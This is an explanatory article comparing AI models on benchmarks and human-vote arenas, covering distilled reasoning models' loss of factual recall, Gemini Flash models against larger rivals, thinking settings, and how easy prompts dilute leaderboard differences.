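The students gained mathematical skill but not knowledge. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave R1 and several of its students trivia questions to answer without access to documents, and compared each model with a version that lacked the reasoning training. One of the two tests they used, SimpleQA, is harder than the other because its makers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

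| Model | SimpleQA, without → with | TriviaQA, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (against DeepSeek-V3) | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Llama 70B student | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen 32B student | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Qwen 14B student | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

The teacher improved on both tests, but every student's average fell. The test format may explain some of the drop. Yao and colleagues put three sample questions with answers in the base models' prompts and, for fairness, did the same for the models they compared them with. DeepSeek warns that examples in the prompt consistently lower R1's performance, and its students may have the same weakness. But it would be surprising if that alone lowered the 8B model's score by 16 points.

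A student might answer fewer questions because it cannot store all the facts or because it fails to retrieve them. Any model can store only a limited amount. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarizes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured about two bits of knowledge per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it saw each fact 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which cannot be compressed or guessed, and estimated 3.6 bits per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a 1.5B model can store about 375 megabytes, and a model of R1's size can store about 168 gigabytes.

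If storage is the limit, better training should not help a small model know more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including questions about when a little-known museum opened and which field a rarely cited computer scientist works in. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, and size explained 91% of the variation.

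Li found no statistically significant advantage for newer models over older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, compared with the roughly 1.29 points expected if knowledge had become more compact as fast as reasoning has. This difference makes sense because a model can use a general method to solve an algebra problem, but not to work out the year a museum opened. The relationship between size and score is loose for individual models, so Li's estimates of a model's size from its score had a margin of about a factor of three in either direction.

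A small model will mostly lack rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that a single formula combining model size with how often a topic appears in text could predict whether a model recalls a fact. A small model may therefore do as well as a large one on a question about a famous person.

The 8B student did worse than the model it came from even though its size had not changed, so storage cannot explain the drop. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the problem is retrieval. On three tests of stored knowledge, the Qwen 32B student did worse than a reasoning model of the same series trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes worse than the ordinary chat version or the base model. It sometimes wrote "Wait...", as R1 does when it changes course, but then kept its first guess. The paper attributes this to the student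 having been trained only on R1's answers, whereas R1 had learned by trial and error when rechecking helps.

Matching the teacher's probabilities can have a similar drawback. He et al. trained a 1B student with a 7B teacher at two stages. In the first stage, which started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. The second stage was shorter and used selected text, with a student already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Distillation still improved reasoning at this stage, but it slowed the learning of facts. It raised the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 40.4% to 57.8%, but lowered its score on TriviaQA from 56.7% to 53.9%.

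They traced this to the teacher's uncertainty. Before the second stage, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about and only 5% of those it was least confident about. So for most of what the student still had to learn, the teacher spread its probability over many wrong answers. For those facts, distillation pushed the student toward the right word about half as strongly as ordinary text did. When the researchers used the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it was most confident, and ordinary text for the rest, average reasoning rose from 26.1% to 44.7% while average recall fell by just one point. With careful training, a small model can therefore improve its reasoning while losing very little factual recall, within the limits of its size.

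### Unfamiliar problems and long documents

Reasoning learned from a teacher can be fragile. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested distilled models on simple word problems about a character named Alice, then varied each problem without changing its structure. A person who could solve one version could solve them all, but the distilled models' success rates differed sharply between versions. On average, 32B reasoning models still did much better than the largest models without such training, so their gain in reasoning was real.

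*SLR* (2025) used puzzles in which a model must find the logical rule behind a set of examples. Distilled models such as the Llama 70B student often began a complicated line of reasoning and lost track of it. The success rate was 96% among the shortest tenth of answers and zero among the longest tenth. *SLR* takes this as a sign that long answers reflect derailment rather than deeper thought. But harder puzzles also require longer answers, so difficulty must account for some of the drop.

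The length of a student model's reasoning may depend only partly on how hard the problem is. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much reasoning models wrote on each problem with the time people needed to solve it. The correlation was 0.53 in the base models and significantly lower in the distilled models, which suggests that the students had learned to write at length but not which problems require it.

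The students do better with long documents. In *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, Wang, Li and Zeng (2025) asked factual questions first without documents and then with 10 to 80 documents, one of which contained the answer.

| Student | No documents, before → after | 10 documents | 80 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 31.2 → 22.6 | 54.9 → 62.9 | 47.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 38.2 → 30.7 | 68.1 → 70.5 | 48.2 → 61.4 |
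| Qwen 32B | 40.2 → 40.7 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 55.5 → 65.0 |
| Llama 70B | 67.4 → 56.1 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 71.5 → 76.3 |

After training, three of the four student models did worse at answering from memory, but all four did better when given 80 documents. They went through the documents one by one and checked details against the question. Their performance also depended less on where the answer was, whereas ordinary models tend to miss material in the middle. A search engine may therefore make up for much of what a student model cannot recall. But every question in this test could be answered from one document, which is easier than combining several.

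*LoongRL* (2025) reports less favorable results. On tests of reasoning over long texts, the 14B student gained 11.8% from distillation, but the 7B student lost 17.7%. Both also became worse at following instructions, by 8.4% and 16.5% respectively. DeepSeek built the 7B model on a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, which may explain part of its decline.

### Small students and strong teachers

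Small models do not always learn more from a stronger teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions had long reasoning with second thoughts and checks, and another was short and direct. The paper also compared solutions from a 72B teacher with solutions from a 3B one. These are the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

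| Student size | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of 3B or less learned more from short solutions than from long ones, and the two smallest learned more from the small teacher than from the large one. For the 3B student, a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones worked better than either alone, with an average of 45.9. Most of the biggest changes in token probability after training were in words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", so these students too had picked up the teacher's style.

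DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned a great deal from a very strong teacher, which seems to contradict this, but it had more than a hundred times as many examples. The starting model may also matter. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5B model already specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. They suspect that small students struggle because they lack the background knowledge that a strong teacher's solutions rely on.

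Comparing students only after training can hide the fact that both became worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) repeated such comparisons and included each student's score before distillation. In most of them, distillation had lowered the score. The students were recent Qwen models that could already reason quite well, and training on a few thousand examples of another model's reasoning harmed that ability more than it helped.

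### What remains of the 2023 conclusion

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitation fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Results from DeepSeek's distilled models refute the claim about problem solving and, for models of 7B parameters or more, the claim about coding. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's text can give a small model real new abilities, and the company that owns the stronger model cannot count on keeping its lead in them.

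The 2023 paper had allowed for two exceptions, very large amounts of imitation data and better base models, and DeepSeek had both. It used about nine times as many examples as the paper did, and its examples also showed the reasoning. The Qwen and Llama models of 2024 were far more capable than the first LLaMA. Because DeepSeek changed all three at once, its results do not show which mattered most. The trivia experiment had already shown that imitation works when the training data closely match the test, and R1's mathematical reasoning closely matched AIME.

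The finding about facts still holds. The students often answered fewer factual questions correctly than the base models they started from, and later work on how much knowledge models can store gives a reason to expect small models to keep lagging on rare facts. Students built on larger base models also still perform better.

The warning about human ratings also holds, because a student model can learn its teacher's confident tone with or without learning its methods. It applies to commercial fast variants as well, to the extent that companies distill them from larger models.

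## Gemini Flash models compared with larger models

Google calls its fast models Flash and, until recently, called its larger models Pro. Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that four Flash models had come out since May, while Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to release in June, was still unreleased in early September. The fourth Flash model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out on September 2.

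In the week of August 31 to September 6, 2026, the new Flash model was already eighth on Arena's text board, 13 points behind Claude Fable 5. With that gap, Fable would be expected to get about 52 of every 100 votes between the two. IT之家 reported margins of error of 9 points for Flash and 5 for Fable, so Fable's lead could be between 3 and 23 points, or 50 to 53 votes in 100. The Flash rating was still preliminary, with 5,125 votes, but even a 23-point lead is small for a model that costs 13 times as much per token.

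### The same models on a capability index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of about ten benchmarks into a capability index called the Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 with its thinking set to high (Artificial Analysis, *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026). Fable 5 had scored 60 in mid-June on version 4.1 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company made minor changes to the index between the two tests, so a one-point difference means little. Voters who found the two models about equally good were right by this measure.

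Google did worse on the new version of the index, 4.2. In the results, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on September 4, Google ranked seventh among AI companies, behind China's Moonshot and Z.ai. Two days earlier, 3.8 Flash had been the cheapest model at its level of ability, but on the new version the models that offered the most ability for their cost all came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai.

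On the later version 4.3, Fable 5 scored 50, the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53, and the best models from Moonshot and Z.ai scored 44, according to an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code. If 3.8 Flash was still behind those two companies' models, it trailed Fable 5 by at least six points. Neither 3.8 Flash nor Fable 5 had changed since the summer, so the wider gap would come from the choice of tests.

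The index isn't fully independent of preferences either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. One of its nine benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and counts for 15% of the total. Part of the AA-Briefcase score comes from three AI judges, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, that compare two models' reports and pick the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation.

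Arena's text board also does little to separate large models from one another. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 53 on that index. Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in June, a week before the index moved to version 4.1. Yet in Arena's September text ranking, Opus 4.6 was second, two points behind Fable. Voters barely separated two models that were nearly 12 points apart on the index, neither of which is a fast variant. So the 13-point Arena gap between Fable and Flash is weak evidence of how far apart the two are in capability.

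Voters distinguish between models much better when the work is harder. On Arena's front-end development board, where models build web pages, the first model led the tenth by 172 points that week, which corresponds to winning 73% of battles between them. On the text board, the lead was 15 points, or 52% of battles.

### Scores on individual tests

A single index can hide large differences between skills. Google publishes a model card with each release, which lists the model's test results and known limits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* compares that model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the large model Google was selling at the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) compares the model two releases later with mid-priced rivals, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested 3.5 Flash for the index in May.

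The table puts these results next to the Arena ratings. Thinking settings are in brackets where available.

| Test | Date (2026) | Flash model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Aug. 31–Sept. 6 | 3.8 Flash (high): 1,494 | Claude Fable 5: 1,507 |
| Arena, code | Aug. 31–Sept. 6 | 3.8 Flash (high): 1,537 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high): 1,552 |
| Intelligence Index, before version 4.1 | May; February | 3.5 Flash (high): 55 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57 |
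| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 and minor update | September; June | 3.8 Flash (high): 59 | Claude Fable 5: 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | May | 3.5 Flash: 40.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 44.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May | 3.5 Flash: 72.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% |
| Retrieval from 1 million tokens | May | 3.5 Flash: 26.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 26.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | August | 3.7 Flash: 65.3% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 69.6% |
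| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | August | 3.7 Flash: 14.9% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 20.8% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | August | 3.7 Flash: 1,525 | GPT-5.6 Terra: 1,578 |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions, many of them in advanced mathematics. In ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In the retrieval test, a model must find a specific passage among several similar ones hidden in a very long text. DeepSWE consists of long software projects, and in Terminal-Bench, models operate a computer by typing commands. In GDPval-AA, judges compare finished pieces of office work in pairs.

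Gemini 3.5 Flash was four or five percentage points behind 3.1 Pro on the two reasoning tests and level with it on retrieval. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 33.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so Flash closed most of a 43-point gap with 3.1 Pro in one generation. It closed less of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 33.7%. That exam requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, which may be why progress was slower.

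### Losses that recur across families

Fast variants from any company should know fewer facts than larger models of the same generation, because small models can store less. Artificial Analysis measures recall with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions with open answers. It scores a model by the formula

score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Declining to answer therefore carries no penalty. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

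Suppose two models can each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses at the other 60 and gets them all wrong, for a score of −20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. The second declines to answer 45 and gets 15 wrong, for a score of 25 and a hallucination rate of 25%. Both give the same number of correct answers, but the second is far safer to rely on.

In June, Fable 5 scored 40 on this test, ahead of the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 33. Artificial Analysis attributed the improvement mainly to more correct answers, and noted that among open models the number of correct answers correlates closely with model size. Google does not publish the size of its Flash models, and Artificial Analysis' launch report on 3.8 Flash gives no separate score for recall, so outsiders cannot tell from these results how much less that model recalls than larger ones. An Arena visitor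 would notice the loss only by asking about something obscure and checking the answer.

Smaller models also tend to fall further behind as tests get harder. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to GPT-5.6 Terra's 87.4%, but Terra solved 40% more tasks than Flash on the harder version 3.0. Terra isn't OpenAI's largest model of that generation. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum thinking setting, while the larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at a setting below its maximum.

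Anthropic's models show the same tendency more strongly. Google's August card lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 55 on the Intelligence Index, five points below Fable 5's score in June. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Gemma 4 12B* gives Sonnet 5 a score of 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index. Fable 5 had scored 50 on version 4.3, so the gap grew from 5 points to about 12.

Some of Sonnet 5's drop, though, probably comes from its own weakness on one of the new tests. Version 4.3 added a version of AutomationBench, in which a model carries out business tasks across programs such as email and spreadsheets. On Google's card, Sonnet 5 scores 10.7% on AutomationBench, against 23.6% for Terra and 30.4% for 3.7 Flash, a small model.

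The gap between small and large models is much narrower at Z.ai. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on version 4.3 of the index, and the full-size GLM-5.3 scored 44. Voters also rated them about equally. On Arena's code board in early September, the Flash model had 1,534 points and the larger one 1,528, with margins of error of 17 and 14. On the front-end board, the Flash model ranked fifteenth and the larger one fourteenth. By both measures, a buyer gives up little by choosing the Flash model, which costs about a ninth as much per token.

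Alibaba's models were further apart in the front-end votes. Its cheaper qwen3.8-flash-next had 1,626 points and its newest large model had 1,686, so the larger model would win 58% or 59% of battles between them. A low price therefore does not imply a fixed loss of ability, even among models that voters judged on the same kind of work.

### Weaknesses of particular models

Comparing several small models suggests that some of their weaknesses are not due to size. In Google's August card, three mid-priced models have almost the same score on the Intelligence Index but very different strengths and weaknesses.

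| Test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 56 | 55 | 57 |
| HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 53.6% | 31.0% | 51.1% |
| Retrieval from 128,000 tokens | 97.0% | 81.5% | 93.5% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.3% | 53.8% | 69.6% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,525 | 1,598 | 1,578 |

Sonnet 5 was far behind the others on expert questions but ahead on office work. If GDPval-AA uses the usual rating scale, Sonnet's 73-point lead over Flash means judges would prefer its work about 60% of the time. Flash was the best of the three at retrieval. None of these gaps can reflect a general weakness of cheaper models, since another cheap model does well on each test.

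The Flash models accept up to a million tokens at once, but at that length Gemini 3.5 Flash found the right passage in only about a quarter of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better, so paying for the larger model would not have avoided this weakness.

How often a model gives false answers depends heavily on its training. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, although both are large models released only months apart. In May, Artificial Analysis attributed Gemini 3.5 Flash's improvement over Gemini 3 Flash partly to fewer hallucinations. A company can evidently train a model to decline more often without making it bigger. This training matters more for a small model because it will usually have more questions it should decline.

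Outdated knowledge is another weakness that has little to do with size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects stops at January 2025, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family. So a visitor who asked 3.8 Flash about a recent event could get an out-of-date answer.

Within two releases, Gemini Flash models caught up with larger models on long software projects, which might seem to require a large model. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 48.6% of the DeepSWE tasks, and 3.7 Flash, based on it, solved 65.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash then scored higher than both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Google's launch comparison, which Agentpedia transcribed.

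### Where a fast variant beats a large model

In the same launch comparison, 3.8 Flash beats Opus 5 and Sol on tests of financial work, legal work and reading complex charts. Google chose the 16 tests, so the comparison probably favors its own model. But the financial, legal and chart tests are realistic tasks with checkable results, and an attractive writing style would not be enough to win.

Age matters as much as size in such comparisons. In mid-June, the most capable model customers could use was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, because Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable. Less than three months later, 3.8 Flash scored 59 on the same index, higher than Opus 4.8 despite being a smaller model.

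Small models can also improve faster. According to Shao, people familiar with Google's work told the Wall Street Journal that Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different approaches at once. The Journal also reported that Google had discarded candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. If so, Gemini 3.5 Pro was missing from the September leaderboard partly because Flash had become so good.

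Other companies' fast variants have made similar gains in value. In an Artificial Analysis chart that Willison discussed on his blog, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 on the index at roughly three cents per task. Several models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and the models that scored higher cost between 40 cents and three dollars per task.

In its own assessment, Google wrote that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but was not independent enough to combine them into a complete research project without human help. It judged that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in this area. A model can therefore lead on long software tasks with a clear goal and still need a person to decide what to do next. Google did not report the same assessment for its rivals' largest models, so this limit may not be specific to fast variants.

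### Thinking settings

All the Flash scores from Artificial Analysis in the first table, and the 1,494 on Arena, are for the high thinking setting. The same model is considerably weaker at lower settings.

| Gemini 3.8 Flash setting | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52 | $0.24 | 0.8 minutes |
| Medium | 57 | $0.41 | not given |
| High | 59 | $0.58 | 2.5 minutes |

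Raising 3.8 Flash's thinking setting from low to high adds seven points, more than twice the improvement from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash at the high setting, but it also makes the model three times slower. On high, 3.8 Flash wrote an average of 48,000 tokens per task, which takes about 2.7 minutes even at 300 tokens per second. Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model, took 2.1 minutes per task on its medium setting, less than 3.8 Flash, which is sold for its speed.

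A Flash model isn't always cheaper to run than a larger one. Gemini 3.5 Flash's tokens cost three times as much as its predecessor's, and it used so many that running the whole index on it cost 75% more than on Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Flash" describes how quickly a model produces each token and does not guarantee a quick or cheap answer. Customers also can't infer much from an Arena rank for the high setting about the low setting, where the model is fastest.

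Extra thinking raised scores only slightly on the text board. Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,502 points at its high setting, eight more than the entry with no setting listed, and the same comparison for Opus 4.6 showed a gain of seven points. Each difference equals about one extra vote in 100. On the front-end board, Opus 5 scored 27 points more at its maximum setting than at high, or about four extra votes in 100. Text voters may ask questions that a model can answer well without much thought, or they may be unable to see the improvement.

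### Flash-Lite above Pro in the French arena

So far, the Flash models that did well in votes also did well on tests of ability. A result from compar:IA, the French government's arena, is harder to explain by ability. In the arena's live ranking on July 27, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with and without style control.

Flash-Lite is a tier below Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes it as a model for large volumes of quick tasks, such as translation and classification. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index in February and was first in six of its ten categories, including knowledge and scientific reasoning. The two models are from the same generation and came out within weeks of each other, so Flash-Lite did not have the advantage of being newer, which 3.8 Flash had over Opus 4.8.

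Formatting and length do not seem to explain the ranking, because it stayed the same after the correction for style. The correction could have missed some other feature of the writing that French users like. Many of their prompts may also have been easy enough for both models to answer well, so that small preferences decided the ranking. Speed may have influenced the votes too, since style control does not adjust for waiting time. The ranking therefore does not establish that Flash-Lite is the more capable model.

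### The Gemini 4 models

Google dropped the names Flash and Pro for its newest generation and named the models after chemical elements. Hydrogen, released on November 12, 2026, comes closest to the old Flash line. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday and multi-step tasks. Six days later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Neon as offering frontier-level ability in complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Carbon is for complex projects and research, according to *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026).

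Neon is another example of how price can be a poor guide to capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon on the Intelligence Index and cost about 17% less per task. Arena's votes ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Carbon first on the text board in the week Neon came out.

Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million tokens, the same as 3.8 Flash's regular input price from January, when Google's introductory discount ends. Google places Hydrogen below Carbon and Argon, which it reserves for deep reasoning over long tasks (Rojas, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*). So Google still sells its larger models for the kind of work where smaller ones have tended to lag most.

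## Models with and without extended thinking on Scale's Showdown

Gemini Flash models differ from their larger rivals in size, age and training, so a close vote between them could have several explanations. A comparison between two settings of the same model is easier to interpret. When Scale AI launched its arena, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025, it entered three of Anthropic's Claude models twice, once with extended thinking and once without. Each model had the same training and stored knowledge in both entries, but reasoned for different amounts before answering, which can also affect the answer's length and polish.

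Extra thinking can raise test scores a good deal, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the Intelligence Index. But on Showdown, the thinking versions of Claude ranked level with or below the ordinary versions. The voters may have been right, because thinking doesn't always help. Kapoor et al. (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that higher reasoning effort made AI agents less accurate in most of their runs.

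### Battles inside ongoing chats

A Showdown battle compares the user's current model with another one. Both answers appear as the models write them. The user chooses the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and then sees the models' names. The chat continues from the winning answer, and the platform suggests switching to the model that wrote it.

Users may already like the model they chose, so Scale's rating calculation includes a term for whether a model is the user's current one. Most users chose the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To keep it from dominating the battles, the platform favors pairs of models with few votes or uncertain results.

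This design collects votes on people's existing chatbot use, which was mostly not very demanding. Scale had an AI model classify the prompts, and it labeled 12.4% as coding and 4.0% as reasoning. Factual questions, small talk and requests for writing were much more common. The model also rated difficulty from 1 to 5 and placed most prompts at level 3 or below. Most people with a primary-school education could answer a level 1 prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?" Level 2 requires high school, level 3 college and level 4 an advanced degree, while level 5 covers math-olympiad problems.

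Users with fewer than 20 battles each accounted for 95.3% of the total, so the voters were not a small group of enthusiasts. Their median age was 31, and about a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Scale AI describes 88.6% of them as having a college degree and more than half as having an advanced or professional one, but its "college" group includes current students, and its "professional" group includes anyone with a bachelor's degree and a professional job.

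### Thinking versions in the rankings

These are the results for the three Claude pairs among the 13 models on the first leaderboard. The scores include Scale's correction for length, formatting and loading time, and the ranks are from before and after that correction.

| Model | Score without thinking | Score with thinking | Ranks before correction (without, with) | Ranks after correction (without, with) |
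|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,094 | 1,067 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,075 | 1,033 | 5, 7 | 3, 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,066 | 1,039 | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |

Two of the three pairs were tied before the correction. After it, the versions without extended thinking led by 26 to 42 points, which corresponds to winning 54% to 56% of battles. Much of the gap therefore comes from the correction, especially the adjustment for loading time. When Scale corrected for loading time alone, Opus 4.1 with thinking fell from second to seventh, while the version without thinking fell only to fourth.

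The correction had this effect because slower answers tended to win more votes, even after accounting for the strength of the models. Scale suggests that users may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer. If so, subtracting the advantage makes sense. But thinking is what makes these models slow, and if it also made their answers better, the correction may remove some of that improvement. Correcting for length raises the same problem. The uncorrected ties are probably the better guide to whether thinking improved Claude's answers. Votes from the French arena provide more direct evidence on the effect of speed.

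Length and formatting mattered on Showdown as they did on Arena. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures are unadjusted, so some of the difference may reflect stronger models writing more. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

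OpenAI's reasoning model o3, by contrast, often left out the codes that Showdown turns into headings and bold type. Correcting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth.

Scale also compared the thinking and ordinary versions of Claude directly and sorted their battles by prompt difficulty. The thinking versions did better on prompts at levels 4 and 5, but there was little difference on easier ones. The hard prompts were too rare to change the overall ranking.

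Scale AI's follow-up post, *SEAL Showdown*, added two more Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each with and without thinking. Before the correction, thinking lowered the rank of three of the five models, left Sonnet 4.5 tied for first and raised Haiku 4.5 by one place. After the correction, all five ranked lower with thinking. The difference may have shrunk since then. On a May 2026 leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company's research arm, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.7 were less than one point apart.

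### How easy prompts dilute a lead

Suppose model A wins 70% of its battles with model B on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones, and one prompt in five is hard. Model A's overall share of the votes is then

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 rating points, and a 54% win rate to about 28. Model A's advantage on hard prompts is unchanged, but its lead on the leaderboard is four-fifths smaller. If only one prompt in twenty were hard, its win rate would be 51% and its lead about 7 points, which is less than the margin of error for many models.

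Easy prompts also make the difference slower to detect. Distinguishing 54% from an even split takes about 600 decisive votes. On the hard prompts alone, about 20 would be enough, and those would be among the first 100 votes. A leaderboard that discarded the four-fifths of its votes that come from easy prompts could therefore show that A is better after collecting one-sixth as many votes.

Dilution can shrink a lead but not reverse it, so it can't fully explain why a thinking version ranks below the ordinary one. Voters must also prefer the ordinary version on some prompts, or the style correction must have lowered the thinking version's score. In the example, if A won only 45% of battles on easy prompts, perhaps because it gave long answers to simple questions, the two models would tie at 50%. If A won less than 45%, it would rank second despite being much better at hard prompts.

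### GPT-5 at three levels of effort

GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model, can think at low, medium or high effort. Scale AI tested all three settings and found that the model ranked lower at higher effort. After the correction for style, GPT-5 was 14th of 22 at low effort, 19th at medium and tied for last at high. The pattern was weaker before the correction, with low and medium tied for 18th and high tied for last. GPT-5 Chat, the non-reasoning model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, tied for first after the correction.

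OpenAI had designed GPT-5 for programming and for work as an agent, so Scale checked whether it did better on coding prompts. At the low setting, it ranked 8th on coding prompts and 10th on others, but at the high setting it ranked 18th on coding prompts and 17th on others. Thinking lowered the Claude models' rankings less on coding prompts. Opus 4.1 tied for first on those prompts with and without thinking, but on other prompts it ranked fifth with thinking and first without. This is consistent with thinking being more useful for code, but the coding ranking was based on fewer votes, which widens the margins of error and produces more ties.

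Scale also considered that people chatting casually might not be judging ability, so it asked annotators to write prompts specifically to find differences between GPT-5 and other models. In the resulting 846 battles, GPT-5 lost most of its decisive battles against 11 of 12 opponents, and won only 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model.

This makes casual voting a less likely explanation, but the annotators were still choosing the answer they preferred, and the post does not report how often the answers were correct. Formatting could also have affected their choices. GPT-5 had its best result, 53%, against o4-mini, and won 45% against o3. Scale had already found that those two models sent poorly formatted text, and GPT-5 may have had the same problem.

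Scale concludes that results on capability benchmarks do not directly predict user preferences. The company sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and its post ends with an advertisement for the data services. It benefits if developers believe that existing benchmarks miss what users want. This is a reason for caution about the general conclusion, but it does not explain why voters preferred one setting of the same model to another.

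### Hard and expert prompts on Arena

Arena has tried to reduce dilution by ranking models separately on difficult prompts, with visitors still deciding which answer wins. It added its first such category in May 2024. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) explain in *Introducing Hard Prompts* that an AI model checks each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, technical accuracy and the need for specialist knowledge. A prompt with at least six counts as hard. "What is cake" has one, while a request for the exact amounts in a homemade nutrient solution for growing lettuce has six.

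The small model Llama 3 8B had been about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts, but it dropped sharply in the hard-prompt category. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Microsoft's small Phi-3 moved up, so hard prompts did not lower the ranking of every weak or small model.

Some of these prompts may only look hard, as Interconnects suspected. One of Li and colleagues' examples of a hard prompt is a famous integral that appears in many calculus textbooks. The category has also grown, from about 20% of prompts in 2024 to what Arena put at about a third in late 2025. On November 22, 2026, it contained 4.5 million of the text board's 9.2 million votes, which is too large a share for the category to remove much dilution.

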